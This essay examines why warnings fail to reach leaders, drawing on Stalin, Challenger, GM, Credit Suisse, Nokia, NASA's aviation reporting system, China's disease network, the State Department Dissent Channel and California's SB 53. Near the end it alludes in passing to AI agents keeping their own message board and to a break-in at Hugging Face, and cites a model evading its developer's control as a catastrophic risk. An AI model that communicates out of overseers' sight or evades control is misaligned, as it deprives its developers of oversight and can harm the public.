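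The same reasoning applies to good news, which weakens the defense. If frightened subordinates would report that no attack was coming 80 percent of the time when one was, and 95 percent of the time when one wasn't, their reassurance should lower the estimated chance of an attack only from 50 percent to about 46. A leader who has shot people for bringing bad news should be at least as suspicious of Golikov as of Churchill, but Stalin seems to have discounted the warnings heavily and the reassurance hardly at all.

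Roberts argues instead that Stalin thought being wrong about the date of the invasion would not be disastrous, because he, like his generals, expected the Red Army to hold the Germans at the border and then counterattack. If so, the worst mistake was overestimating the Red Army, and better intelligence on German plans would not have corrected it. On June 21, the day before the invasion, Merkulov sent the leadership a recorded conversation about how unprepared the Soviet Union was for war, according to the Presidential Library.

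### Answering a report without obeying it

Stalin could have kept Fitin honest without believing his source. He apparently ordered the Berlin station to check the report, and he could have done so without first announcing his own conclusion. He could also have said what evidence would change his mind. By June 21 the Germans were removing the barbed wire along the border, their merchant ships were leaving Riga half loaded, and their Moscow embassy was telling staff to move inside. Germany might have done some of this as a bluff if it was planning an ultimatum, but these signs were much easier to check than a rumor about a date, and officers could have looked for them without contradicting anyone.

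Precautions could also be partial. On the afternoon of June 21, Stalin raised Moscow's air defenses to 75 percent readiness, which committed him to very little. That night Timoshenko and Zhukov brought him a draft order for troops to take up their positions on the border. Ziemke, a military historian, writes that Stalin replaced it with a warning to be alert for provocations and take "no other measures" without special orders. His fear of provoking Hitler was reasonable. Gorodetsky doubts that he had any safe alternative, though Anderson thinks he had more room to act. Either way, by substituting the warning, Stalin signaled to commanders that overreacting would be more dangerous for them personally than underreacting, and the commander in the Baltic seems to have understood it that way.

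It would have been easier for Mao to keep Peng's letter private, reject every word of it and leave Peng in his job. Officials would have learned that they could be wrong in front of Mao and survive, which is most of what an honest reporting system needs. A leader doesn't have to agree with the reports, and one who agreed with every alarming report would soon get too many of them, because security offices would learn that alarming reports are rewarded. It would make more sense to punish people for hiding what they knew, but not for honest mistakes, even embarrassing ones.

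A dictator can tolerate some unwelcome news. Dimitrov says that Bulgaria's Zhivkov asked his associates to tell him the jokes people were making about him, and by the 1960s wanted the authorities to stop prosecuting people who told them. His associates claimed in their memoirs that he laughed. Dimitrov doesn't trust memoirs and has found nothing in the archives to confirm this, but whether Zhivkov laughed matters much less than the decision not to prosecute.

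## How corporate warnings stop short of the board

Large companies and agencies write escalation rules so that getting bad news to the top doesn't depend on one person's courage. The rules set out which problems must be reported up, to whom and how quickly. NASA, General Motors and Credit Suisse all had such rules, and Nokia's top managers held regular review meetings. People lower down had seen the problem in all four cases, but seven astronauts still died on the space shuttle Challenger, GM took 11 years to deal with a fault linked to at least 13 deaths, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on one client, and Nokia lost the smartphone market.

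### The standard escalation ladder

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for the bank's board, describes a fairly complete version of the usual five-step ladder. Archegos was a New York firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It made its bets through Prime Services, the part of the bank that finances hedge funds' trades and takes a deposit, called margin, to cover possible losses.

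| Step | Purpose | Credit Suisse's version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Runs the activity and answers for its losses | Prime Services, with its own in-house risk team |
| Severity threshold | Shows when a problem is too big for the owner to keep | Limits on what the bank could lose if a client defaulted, in ordinary conditions and in a market crash |
| Independent risk function | Sets the limits and challenges the owner | Credit Risk Management, which did not report to the business |
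| Committee | Decides what to do about the worst cases | A monthly meeting of senior investment bank executives |
| Board report | Tells directors about the largest risks | Papers for the board and its risk committee |

NASA's version had four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Project managers at NASA's centers reviewed the certificates, a program manager reviewed the whole shuttle, and an associate administrator in Washington chaired the final review.

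The threshold probably matters most, because it is supposed to stop managers from filtering out serious problems. But someone still has to decide whether a problem has crossed it.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 degrees, and hot gas had blown past some of them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

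According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), Thiokol then held a first conference call with NASA's Marshall center at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the program manager one level up. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

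On a second call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, disputed the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching and stopped when they could see that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of it.

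Normally, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that a booster was safe. Lund testified that this time he felt he had to prove it was unsafe, and that he noticed the reversal only several days later. Boisjoly had no figures when asked to quantify the danger, though he had been trying to get the data since October. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that proof was impossible, since five of the seals did not fail the next day. Anyone who demands proof of failure will reject correct warnings about a risk.

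At about 11:30 that night, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas had forced the recovery ships back toward port, so NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes, and they briefly discussed ice on the launch pad. They did not mention the O-rings. NASA's written launch criteria required a discussion of weather in the recovery area but did not cover the temperature of the joints, so the call followed the escalation rule as written. Mulloy told the Commission that the seals were a matter for his own level and had been resolved there.

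Thiokol overruled its engineers' warning under pressure from Marshall. Reinartz then decided not to pass the warning on to Aldrich or to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator, as he confirmed under questioning. At five in the morning Mulloy told Marshall's director that there had been a concern and that it was settled, but the director was not in the chain that approved launches. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

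### How damage became normal

The O-rings had been giving trouble for years, and since December 1982 NASA had classed them as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a joint came back with damage to its reserve O-ring, Marshall imposed a constraint meant to stop further launches until someone dealt with the problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

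They might have learned about the damage another way, because each project had to log anything abnormal on a flight and formally close the matter with Aldrich's office. But by then Marshall no longer counted O-ring erosion as abnormal, so nobody logged it. One early flight review gave figures for the erosion, but later reviews mentioned only that it had happened again and was not a concern.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* looks at the same events through the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book on the launch decision. Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. A part does something its designers never intended, nothing terrible happens, and the people responsible begin to accept it. The next, slightly worse case then looks like a small step.

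Vaughan and the Rogers Commission disagree about how much individuals were to blame. The Commission concluded that NASA had played down the joint problem in briefings as it grew worse, and that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. Vaughan thought the managers had mostly followed the rules and made decisions that seemed reasonable in light of earlier ones. Mulloy's testimony fits Vaughan's account better. He insisted that he had told "everyone" about the O-rings, and records from the time suggest that managers at his level sincerely believed there was plenty of margin. This is still worrying, because a manager who sincerely thinks a problem is minor feels no guilt that might push him to report it.

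### Limits that nobody enforced

Something similar happened at Credit Suisse, where the thresholds were numerical. The bank's main limit on its potential loss from Archegos was $20 million. The potential loss was more than ten times that in April 2020 and nearly $530 million by August. Staff had some excuse for ignoring it, because the bank had changed the formula for calculating potential losses in January and both risk teams had come to distrust the results for every client.

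They had much less excuse with the second limit, which capped projected losses in a market crash at $250 million. On July 22, Archegos's projected losses were $828 million, and they exceeded the limit almost every week until Archegos collapsed. Prime Services proposed using a scenario called "Bad Week" instead of "Severe Equity Crash," and Credit Risk Management agreed, but Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit. In February 2021, just after lowering Archegos's credit rating, Credit Risk Management raised the first limit to $50 million and the second to $500 million. The bank's own guidance set a maximum of $10 million on the first limit for clients with the new rating.

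In 2020 the credit analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor that the in-house risk team was short of experienced people and was led by a salesperson who was still learning the job. The supervisor agreed, and their department got Archegos onto the agenda of a new oversight committee that September. The bank had created the committee after losing $214 million on another fund, partly to catch this kind of client earlier.

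The committee discussed Archegos, set no deadline and did not return to it for more than five months. On March 8, 2021, its members heard that Archegos's positions had reached $20 billion, against $5 billion for the next-largest client. They gave the head of the in-house risk team about a week to make progress on better terms, after which he was to ask for another $250 million in margin. The bank had proposed more than five times as much to Archegos two weeks earlier. Archegos ignored that proposal and asked for money back, and the bank paid it $2.4 billion between March 11 and 19. On March 24 Archegos said it could not meet the next day's margin call.

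The warning stopped at that committee. The head of equities and the investment bank's chief risk officer attended both discussions, but neither appears to have told his boss about Archegos before March 24. The name had meanwhile been passed upward in writing. It appeared 45 times in the materials of four other risk committees in 2020 and 2021, but in the minutes of only eight meetings, where the discussions were brief and reassuring. It appeared once in the board's papers, on page 47 of a set of appendices, on a slide with many other clients.

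### Committees without a decision-maker

GM had even more committees. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The lawyer Anton Valukas told the Senate that GM hired him in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*). Investigators interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents about a fault in some 2.6 million cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

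The warning was first held back because staff judged the problem too minor to count as a safety issue. A letter by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, quotes Valukas's finding that staff classed the original report on the Cobalt as a non-safety issue, reasoning that a driver whose engine stalled could still steer to the side of the road. Engineers then had to argue for repairing what was considered an inconvenience, at a company under heavy pressure to cut costs.

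In November 2004 they took possible solutions to two committees, and neither acted. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes two gestures that employees had named. In the "GM nod," everyone agreed to a plan, left the room and did nothing. In the "GM salute," people crossed their arms and pointed at someone else. Valukas tried to find out who had been in charge of the decision and found the answer "impenetrable," according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

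Insurance Journal (2014) reports that GM lawyers did not heed later warnings that the company could be liable for punitive damages, and that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

A committee can make better-informed decisions, but each member can also assume that another will follow up on them. This can happen even with two people. The two co-heads of Prime Services each told the lawyers that he was not responsible for the American business that dealt with Archegos, though both had been receiving a weekly report on Archegos since November 2019.

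### Inquiries that the board paid for

GM's board and its chief executive, Mary Barra, hired Valukas, the chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM. He found that top officials, including Barra, had known few details about the switch. Paul, Weiss worked for a committee of Credit Suisse directors and saw no evidence that anyone had escalated Archegos to the board. Both findings may well be true, but they also suited the clients, since a director who never received a warning is in a much better position than one who received it and did nothing.

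Both reports have gaps. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objects that Valukas ignored 2,004 death and injury claims about the recalled cars, which GM itself had reported to the government, and interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the defective part. A claim does not prove that the switch caused an injury, but someone at GM was evidently keeping track of the claims.

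Warnings at Credit Suisse had another route upward. *Risk.net*'s *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that American rules require the board or chief executive of a unit that deals in swaps, the contracts Archegos mostly used, to review a risk report every quarter. The Paul, Weiss report does not mention this duty. The bank's chief financial officer, David Mathers, was also chief executive of the units that held the Archegos trades, although it is not known who was responsible for the quarterly reports. The president, rather than NASA's management, appointed the Rogers Commission, so its account of where the warning stopped deserves more trust than the Paul, Weiss report's.

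### Fear at Nokia

Nokia's share of world smartphone sales fell from 49 percent in 2007 to 34 percent in 2010. Its leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before the launch, and the chief executive kept pressing for a touch screen. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines why a company that saw the threat and had plenty of money could not respond. It draws on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

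The study found that top managers feared Apple, Google and the next quarter's results, so they demanded phones quickly. Middle managers feared the top managers. Several described the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at people, and another executive pounding a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Middle managers therefore promised whatever schedule their superiors wanted. One top manager recalled that phones arrived a year or two late, but in conversation they were always a month or two away. Six months therefore seemed like a long delay, so nobody started software improvements that would have taken that long.

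Most of these warnings were lost in review meetings or just before them. One manager thought a deadline was insanely optimistic, but his heart raced at the idea of mentioning it and he kept quiet. Another remembered a supervisor who had the points on a chart moved to make progress look better. Units behind schedule sometimes waited for another unit to admit a delay first, so they could ask for extra weeks without taking the blame.

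Top managers overruled other warnings. A software manager who told them their plans were unrealistic lost some of his responsibilities to people who promised more. Top managers wanted a "can-do" attitude and tended to hear a realistic schedule as pessimism. None of them was a software engineer, so they couldn't judge a prototype for themselves.

### Why people stay silent, and what might help

Nokia's managers gave several reasons for staying silent besides being shouted at. They had to reapply for their own jobs during frequent reorganizations. Finland had few comparable employers, so losing a job at Nokia also meant losing much of their social standing. They avoided criticizing colleagues in front of the chief executive because those colleagues would criticize them in return. Some had decided that speaking up to top managers would not improve anything.

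Vuori and Huy argue that this was mostly an emotional reaction and only partly a career calculation. One manager knew that hiding a problem would hurt him more later, and compared hiding it to putting off the dentist. If they are right, a written promise not to punish anyone may do little for a person who is afraid in the meeting. In 27 follow-up conversations, 22 people confirmed that they had meant actual fear. This is useful but not conclusive, because fear is a more sympathetic explanation than ambition, and the interviews took place after Nokia had failed. The researchers did find personal notes, press reports and a consultant's report from 2005 to 2007 that described fear or a lack of courage at the time. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them agreed with the main findings.

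The people who did speak up tended to need Nokia less. One, who had worked there for more than 15 years and earned millions of euros, told top managers exactly what he thought, and they sidelined him. Financial independence may make people more candid, but it does not ensure that managers will listen.

A later study, Vuori and Huy's *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (2022), covers Nokia's turnaround, following the company from 2007 to 2013, when it gave up phones for network equipment. Aalto University reports that the study drew on 120 interviews, nine of them with board members. The board set new norms for how directors and top managers talked to each other, which increased trust. It also asked for many options instead of one plan and pushed managers to look at data that contradicted their instincts. Having several options should make it easier to criticize any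 one of them. But a study of one company has no comparison group, so it cannot measure how much more people spoke up or how much of the change was due to the norms. A new strategy and the shock of failure could have had the same effect.

Inviting objections does not seem to be enough. At the end of the Challenger call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the recommendation to launch, and nobody answered. Boisjoly had already made his case twice and thought there was no point in going on. Confidential reporting, which aviation uses, avoids some of this because people don't have to raise the problem with their boss.

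GM and Credit Suisse responded by punishing employees. GM fired 15 for misconduct or failure to act, according to Fortune (2014). Credit Suisse disciplined nearly two dozen people, dismissed nine, and canceled or took back $70 million in bonuses, according to Fortune (2021). Employees who saw this may have concluded that staying silent was dangerous, but also that it was safer never to see a written warning. Valukas had already found GM staff reluctant to put safety concerns in writing.

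### The warnings that did not come true

An inquiry starts from a disaster and works backward to the people who predicted it. It rarely looks at predictions that turned out wrong, and investigators are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission treated Challenger as a predictable accident, and this interpretation has dominated discussion ever since.

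The evidence looked less clear on the night. The shuttle had flown successfully 24 times. Gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75 degrees, which weakened the argument that cold was to blame. Hardy testified that the call was much like discussions before many other flights, and those flights had presumably gone well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization receives 200 serious warnings a year and two of them come true. In both cases, a specialist objected and a manager disagreed. Investigators who read only those two files will conclude that managers should listen to specialists. But if specialists and managers also disagreed in 60 of the other 198 cases, a disputed warning has only about a 3 percent chance of coming true, compared with 1 percent for all warnings. An organization that stopped work over every such dispute would stop 62 times a year and get little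 done.

Three percent is still high enough to justify a minor precaution. Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy worried that a permanent 53-degree rule might ground the shuttle until April. His objection to the rule was fair, but it was a poor reason not to wait a few hours. Telling Aldrich would have taken no extra effort, since Mulloy and Reinartz were already on the phone with him.

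Credit Suisse's decision can also be judged on what the committee knew at the time. Its papers for March 8 listed a worst-case loss on Archegos of $1.46 billion and revenue from Archegos of a little over $40 million a year. On those figures, the business was not worth having if the yearly chance of such a loss was above about 3 percent, even before subtracting costs. The committee could have worked this out without foreseeing the actual loss, which was nearly four times as large. In the bank's defense, Archegos had never missed a margin payment.

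GM's classification of the fault is the easiest of its decisions to criticize without hindsight, because its staff could have known that stalling was a safety defect without predicting 13 deaths. The Center for Auto Safety counts more than 300 safety recalls over stalling, and GM had lost a court case in the 1970s over whether a loss of power on the road is a safety defect.

Hindsight is a bigger problem for the Nokia study, because hardly anyone investigates fear at a successful company. Vuori and Huy acknowledge in a footnote that Apple's Steve Jobs was also notorious for frightening his middle managers. They suggest that this did less harm at Apple because Jobs spent part of every day for six months helping to refine the iPhone's display, so he was hard to mislead about the phone's progress.

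## Reporting channels that bypass line managers

On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's warning stopped with one NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz. A bypass channel is meant to get around such a manager. American aviation, Chinese public health and the US State Department have had one for more than 20 years. Aviation workers send about 100,000 reports a year through theirs, while American diplomats have typically sent about nine a year. The Chinese network failed in the kind of emergency officials built it for.

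### The arithmetic of a second route

If a report must go through five managers who each pass on 80 percent of bad news, it reaches the leader with probability 0.33. Suppose the same report also travels by a second, independent route with the same odds. The leader misses it only if both routes fail, which happens with probability 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45, so at least one copy arrives with probability 0.55. A third route raises this to 0.70, and six routes are needed to exceed 0.90.

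Extra routes don't help if one person can block all of them. If every route ends with the same official, who holds back two-thirds of bad news, a report that this official dislikes fails on every route, and the probability that bad news gets through is 0.33 again.

Routes can also fail together because everyone finds the same subjects awkward. A second route then helps much more if it has fewer layers. If each manager passes on only 60 percent of reports about such a subject, 8 percent get past five managers. Adding a second chain of five similar managers raises that to 15 percent, while adding a channel with a single, equally reluctant reader raises it to 63 percent.

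A leader can also use two routes to estimate how many problems have gone unreported. Suppose each route delivers reports of 33 problems, and 11 of those problems appear on both. The second route carried a third of the problems that the first did, so it probably carries about a third of all problems, which implies a total of about 100. The leader has heard of 55 and can guess that another 45 exist. This guess will be too low if both routes mostly carry the same easy subjects.

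*Dictatorship and Information* treats redundant reporting as a way for regimes to cope with officials who distort information. In Bulgaria, the party, State Security and the national telegraph agency all reported on discontent, so an official who left a shortage out of one report risked leaders reading about it in another. This works only if someone compares the reports. Dimitrov writes that under Argentina's military government of 1976–1983, intelligence collection was uncoordinated and repression was excessive and crudely targeted. The reports also have to be separate, and in Leningrad the party and police reports were not entirely so.

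### How NASA handles reports from pilots

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. NASA (2021) recounts that the pilots told their company, but that there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in May 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports because people would not trust an agency that could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA runs it with FAA funding and has no power over an airline pilot's career.

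Pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews can file reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions, which would be impossible if the reports were anonymous.

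The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. After analyzing the report, NASA returns this strip to the reporter, removes all other identifying details and destroys the original. It then adds the coded accounts of the reports it has studied closely to a public online database. The FAA may not ask NASA for information that could identify a reporter, and NASA may not release it.

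The strip also serves as proof of filing, which the reporter may need to claim immunity. The FAA can still find that someone broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their certificate if the violation was inadvertent, they filed within 10 days of it or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. The policy excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence. These limits keep pilots from using the form to escape penalties for deliberate violations. They also give pilots with a recent violation less reason to report, though those pilots may well have something useful to report.

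When a report describes a hazard, the analysts send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. They send urgent alerts as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices, and raise some of both on a monthly call with the FAA. NASA cannot order anyone to act. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport replied that a taxiway area met the standards, but it would enlarge a painted X there and move it closer to the runway edge. After another notice, the FAA agreed to correct a discrepancy between two charts in the direction of a holding pattern.

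These repairs were cheap, and nobody had to admit that a major decision had been wrong. The system's record is therefore weak evidence of how well a similar channel would carry a warning that threatened its readers' plans.

### China's direct disease reporting network

China started its direct reporting network in 2004, after local leaders' reluctance to share bad news had slowed the response to SARS. According to a New York Times investigation that ran in the NZ Herald, hospitals were supposed to enter patients' details into a computer so that health officers in Beijing could see them within hours. Doctors who could not identify an infection could log it as "pneumonia of unknown etiology."

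The network seemed to work. In 2013 it carried reports of a dangerous bird flu, which hospitals had to file within two hours of confirming a case. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill that tested how quickly they could trace an infection in a feverish traveler from abroad and notify Beijing. The drill apparently did not test whether a hospital would report an outbreak that had started in its own city and might embarrass local leaders.

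In Wuhan in December 2019, worried doctors called local disease control centers about patients with a strange pneumonia. Their hospitals could have entered the cases directly into the reporting system, but hospitals also answered to the local party bureaucracy and were used to deferring to local health officials about troublesome infections. The disease control centers were no more independent, since, as Dali Yang explains, they reported in practice to their own local governments and health commissions.

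By December 30 the local centers had counted 25 cases but had entered none of them in the network. The first entries came on January 3, after Beijing had learned of the outbreak from leaked documents. That day a district official told a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital to "report only after superiors had notified us." The city's health commission also began counting only patients with a link to the seafood market, directly or through another patient. This excluded the cases that would have been the best evidence of wider spread.

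Local officials therefore controlled both the ordinary reporting route and the one meant to bypass them. Xinhua's confidential reports were another route, but they did not correct leaders' understanding either. According to one study cited in the investigation, aggressive action a week earlier, in mid-January, could have cut infections by two-thirds.

Gatekeeping may not be the whole explanation. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) found that several laboratories' test results from December entered a disease control system designed to alert top health officials, but that nobody responded. The two accounts seem to conflict, perhaps because laboratory results and patient records went through different parts of the system. If Caixin is right, someone who could have seen the results either did not understand them or did not act.

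China has since changed its laws. Two statutes that took effect in September and November 2025 forbid officials to conceal outbreaks or interfere with reporting, and lawmakers added protection for people who report. Under a November 2025 notice, provincial disease control authorities must build up hotlines, websites and WeChat accounts where the public can report signs of an outbreak. Since February 2026, the first person or institution to report a major outbreak can also receive a reward.

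The public lines add some independence because callers don't have to work for a hospital. But the provinces run many of them, so a provincial official might still be able to keep an outbreak quiet. Yang expects the reforms to help, but to help least in the first days of an outbreak, when there is still uncertainty.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel carries disagreement with a policy, which is harder for a leader to welcome than news of a faulty chart. It grew out of the Vietnam War. In 1970 a group of American diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, which leaked. President Richard Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire them. *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt and Holzer, reports that the diplomats kept their jobs but came under intense pressure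 to keep quiet. The department gave its staff a formal right to dissent in February 1971. Instructions that November stressed that dissent should stay "in-house," at least at first, and in 1972 the department made one office responsible for acting on the messages.

*The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) describes the rules as of that year. Any US citizen working for the department or for USAID, the foreign aid agency, could send a message about a substantive policy question. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, had two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply. It forwarded the message to the secretary and a few other senior officials, and the sender could ask for wider or narrower circulation. Ambassadors had to help transmit messages and protect senders from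 reprisal.

Few people use the State Department's Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year, with a record 33 in 1977. The department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017, so the average is roughly one message a year for every 2,800 employees.

Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, was the first to test the new right. In April 1971 his consulate sent a telegram protesting the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The administration kept its policy and had Blood reassigned to Washington. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2017), one reason the protest failed was that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a go-between in secret contacts with China. Neither Blood nor the secretary of state, William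 Rogers, knew this. The telegram could reach Rogers without reaching anyone both willing and able to answer its argument.

The Congressional Research Service looked at the few messages that are public and concluded that dissents "may rarely impact foreign policy." Messages about the Iraq war, Syria and the 2017 travel ban do not seem to have changed anything. It found one exception, a 1992 message on Bosnia that gets some credit for prompting the Dayton peace accords of 1995. That message also leaked, so the publicity may have had more effect than the channel.

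Berndt and Holzer disagree, writing that messages have led officials to review policies, adapt them or delay carrying them out, and that some dissenters have met with the secretary. Outsiders can't verify much of this because the recent evidence is classified, and Holzer used to oversee the channel. But the public messages are a skewed sample too, because messages seem most likely to leak when they attack a president's best-known policies, which a memo is least likely to change. Bird's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984) describes a more modest dissent, in which an officer in Geneva objected to the practice of opposing every new expense that a UN organization proposed. Messages like that may succeed more often, but nobody outside the department can calculate the success rate.

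A channel that rarely changes anything can still be useful to leaders because it can absorb dissent without requiring them to act on it. The dissenter follows the proper procedure, the department replies, and the argument stays out of the newspapers. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) says the Nixon administration distorted the State Department's Dissent Channel by presenting it to the public as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence. Still, some warnings that would otherwise have been lost reach leaders, and even if they overrule them, they will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

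### Why people trust one channel and avoid another

Pilots send their reports to people who cannot demote them, whereas diplomats send theirs to the leaders of the organization that decides their next posting. To copy aviation's approach, an AI lab would need someone outside its chain of command to receive reports. This could be an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside the company.

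A written promise to protect reporters is not enough without a record of keeping it. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity in more than 1.4 million reports. Air traffic controllers could use NASA's reporting system from the start but seldom did. In late 2009, NASA began receiving copies of reports from ATSAP, a new program for controllers. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers' share of the reports NASA received each year then rose from about 1 percent to about 10 percent, and their reports became more candid and detailed. Some of the increase may reflect the automatic copies.

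The State Department's record is much less reassuring. The department still promises in its manual (*Post Organization*, 2026) that staff may use the Dissent Channel "without fear of pressure or penalty." But when about 1,000 diplomats reportedly signed a dissent message against the travel ban in 2017, White House press secretary Sean Spicer responded with what The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* calls a thinly veiled threat. The department's Office of Inspector General later found that officials had ended a career employee's assignment in Policy Planning, the office that handles dissent messages, after discussing the employee's perceived political views, though that case did not involve a dissent message. According to POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, the federal office for whistleblowers considers it "untested" whether the law protects use of a dissent channel.

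Some diplomats still take the risk, including ten officers who sent a message in 2025 opposing the dismantling of USAID. The message did not save the agency, but The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits it with prompting inquiries in Congress. The officers also received an award for dissent at a ceremony of the diplomats' professional association, AFSA. Colleagues can see from such an award that somebody values dissent, but not that the department does. In AFSA's *New Report Finds U.S. Foreign Service at a Breaking Point*, nearly a third of respondents said they had reconsidered their career plans since January 2025, with fear of retaliation among the reasons.

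People also need to see that reports have an effect. NASA has published a monthly newsletter of lessons from reports since 1979, and anyone can search its database, so a pilot who has never filed a report can see what became of other people's. A diplomat who sends a dissent gets a personal reply, but colleagues normally see neither the message nor the answer. Berndt and Holzer defend this secrecy because it lets people write frankly, and they may be right, but it also means that successful dissents do little to encourage others.

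A channel that people trust can receive more reports than its staff can read. ASRS began with about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 408 per working day. Many probably describe minor mistakes, because filing can protect a pilot from a penalty. NASA's figures imply about one alert for every 190 reports before 2014 and one for every 600 from 2014 to 2023. The rate may have fallen because the newer reports are less serious, because more of them describe hazards NASA already knows about, or because analysts have less time for each one.

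Discouraging minor reports would be risky, because analysts may need several of them to notice a pattern. Dimitrov told CACR that Xi Jinping's father was among the Chinese officials who thought more complaints were better. But more reports help only if someone reads them properly. In an older InvestigateWest article, the director of ASRS at the time said its funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20 percent. NASA keeps at least a broad category for every report but destroys the originals, so an analyst who later suspects a pattern may be unable to reread them.

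## The channels AI developers have for raising safety concerns

Since January 1, 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to give some employees an anonymous way to report public dangers. The channel is more like the State Department's Dissent Channel than NASA's reporting system for pilots, because each report goes to the organization it is about.

### How California's law works

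*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law doesn't cover companies below that threshold, however capable their models are. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel.

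An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused.

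A quarterly schedule is slow for an emergency. If reports are filed evenly through the year and directors see them every 90 days, the average wait is 45 days. If someone had filed a report in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team first noticed the agents' message board, the directors could easily have received it after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The law allows a company to tell its directors sooner.

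The threshold for a report is also high. An employee worried about careless passwords, for example, has to connect them to a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

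Developers must also report to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

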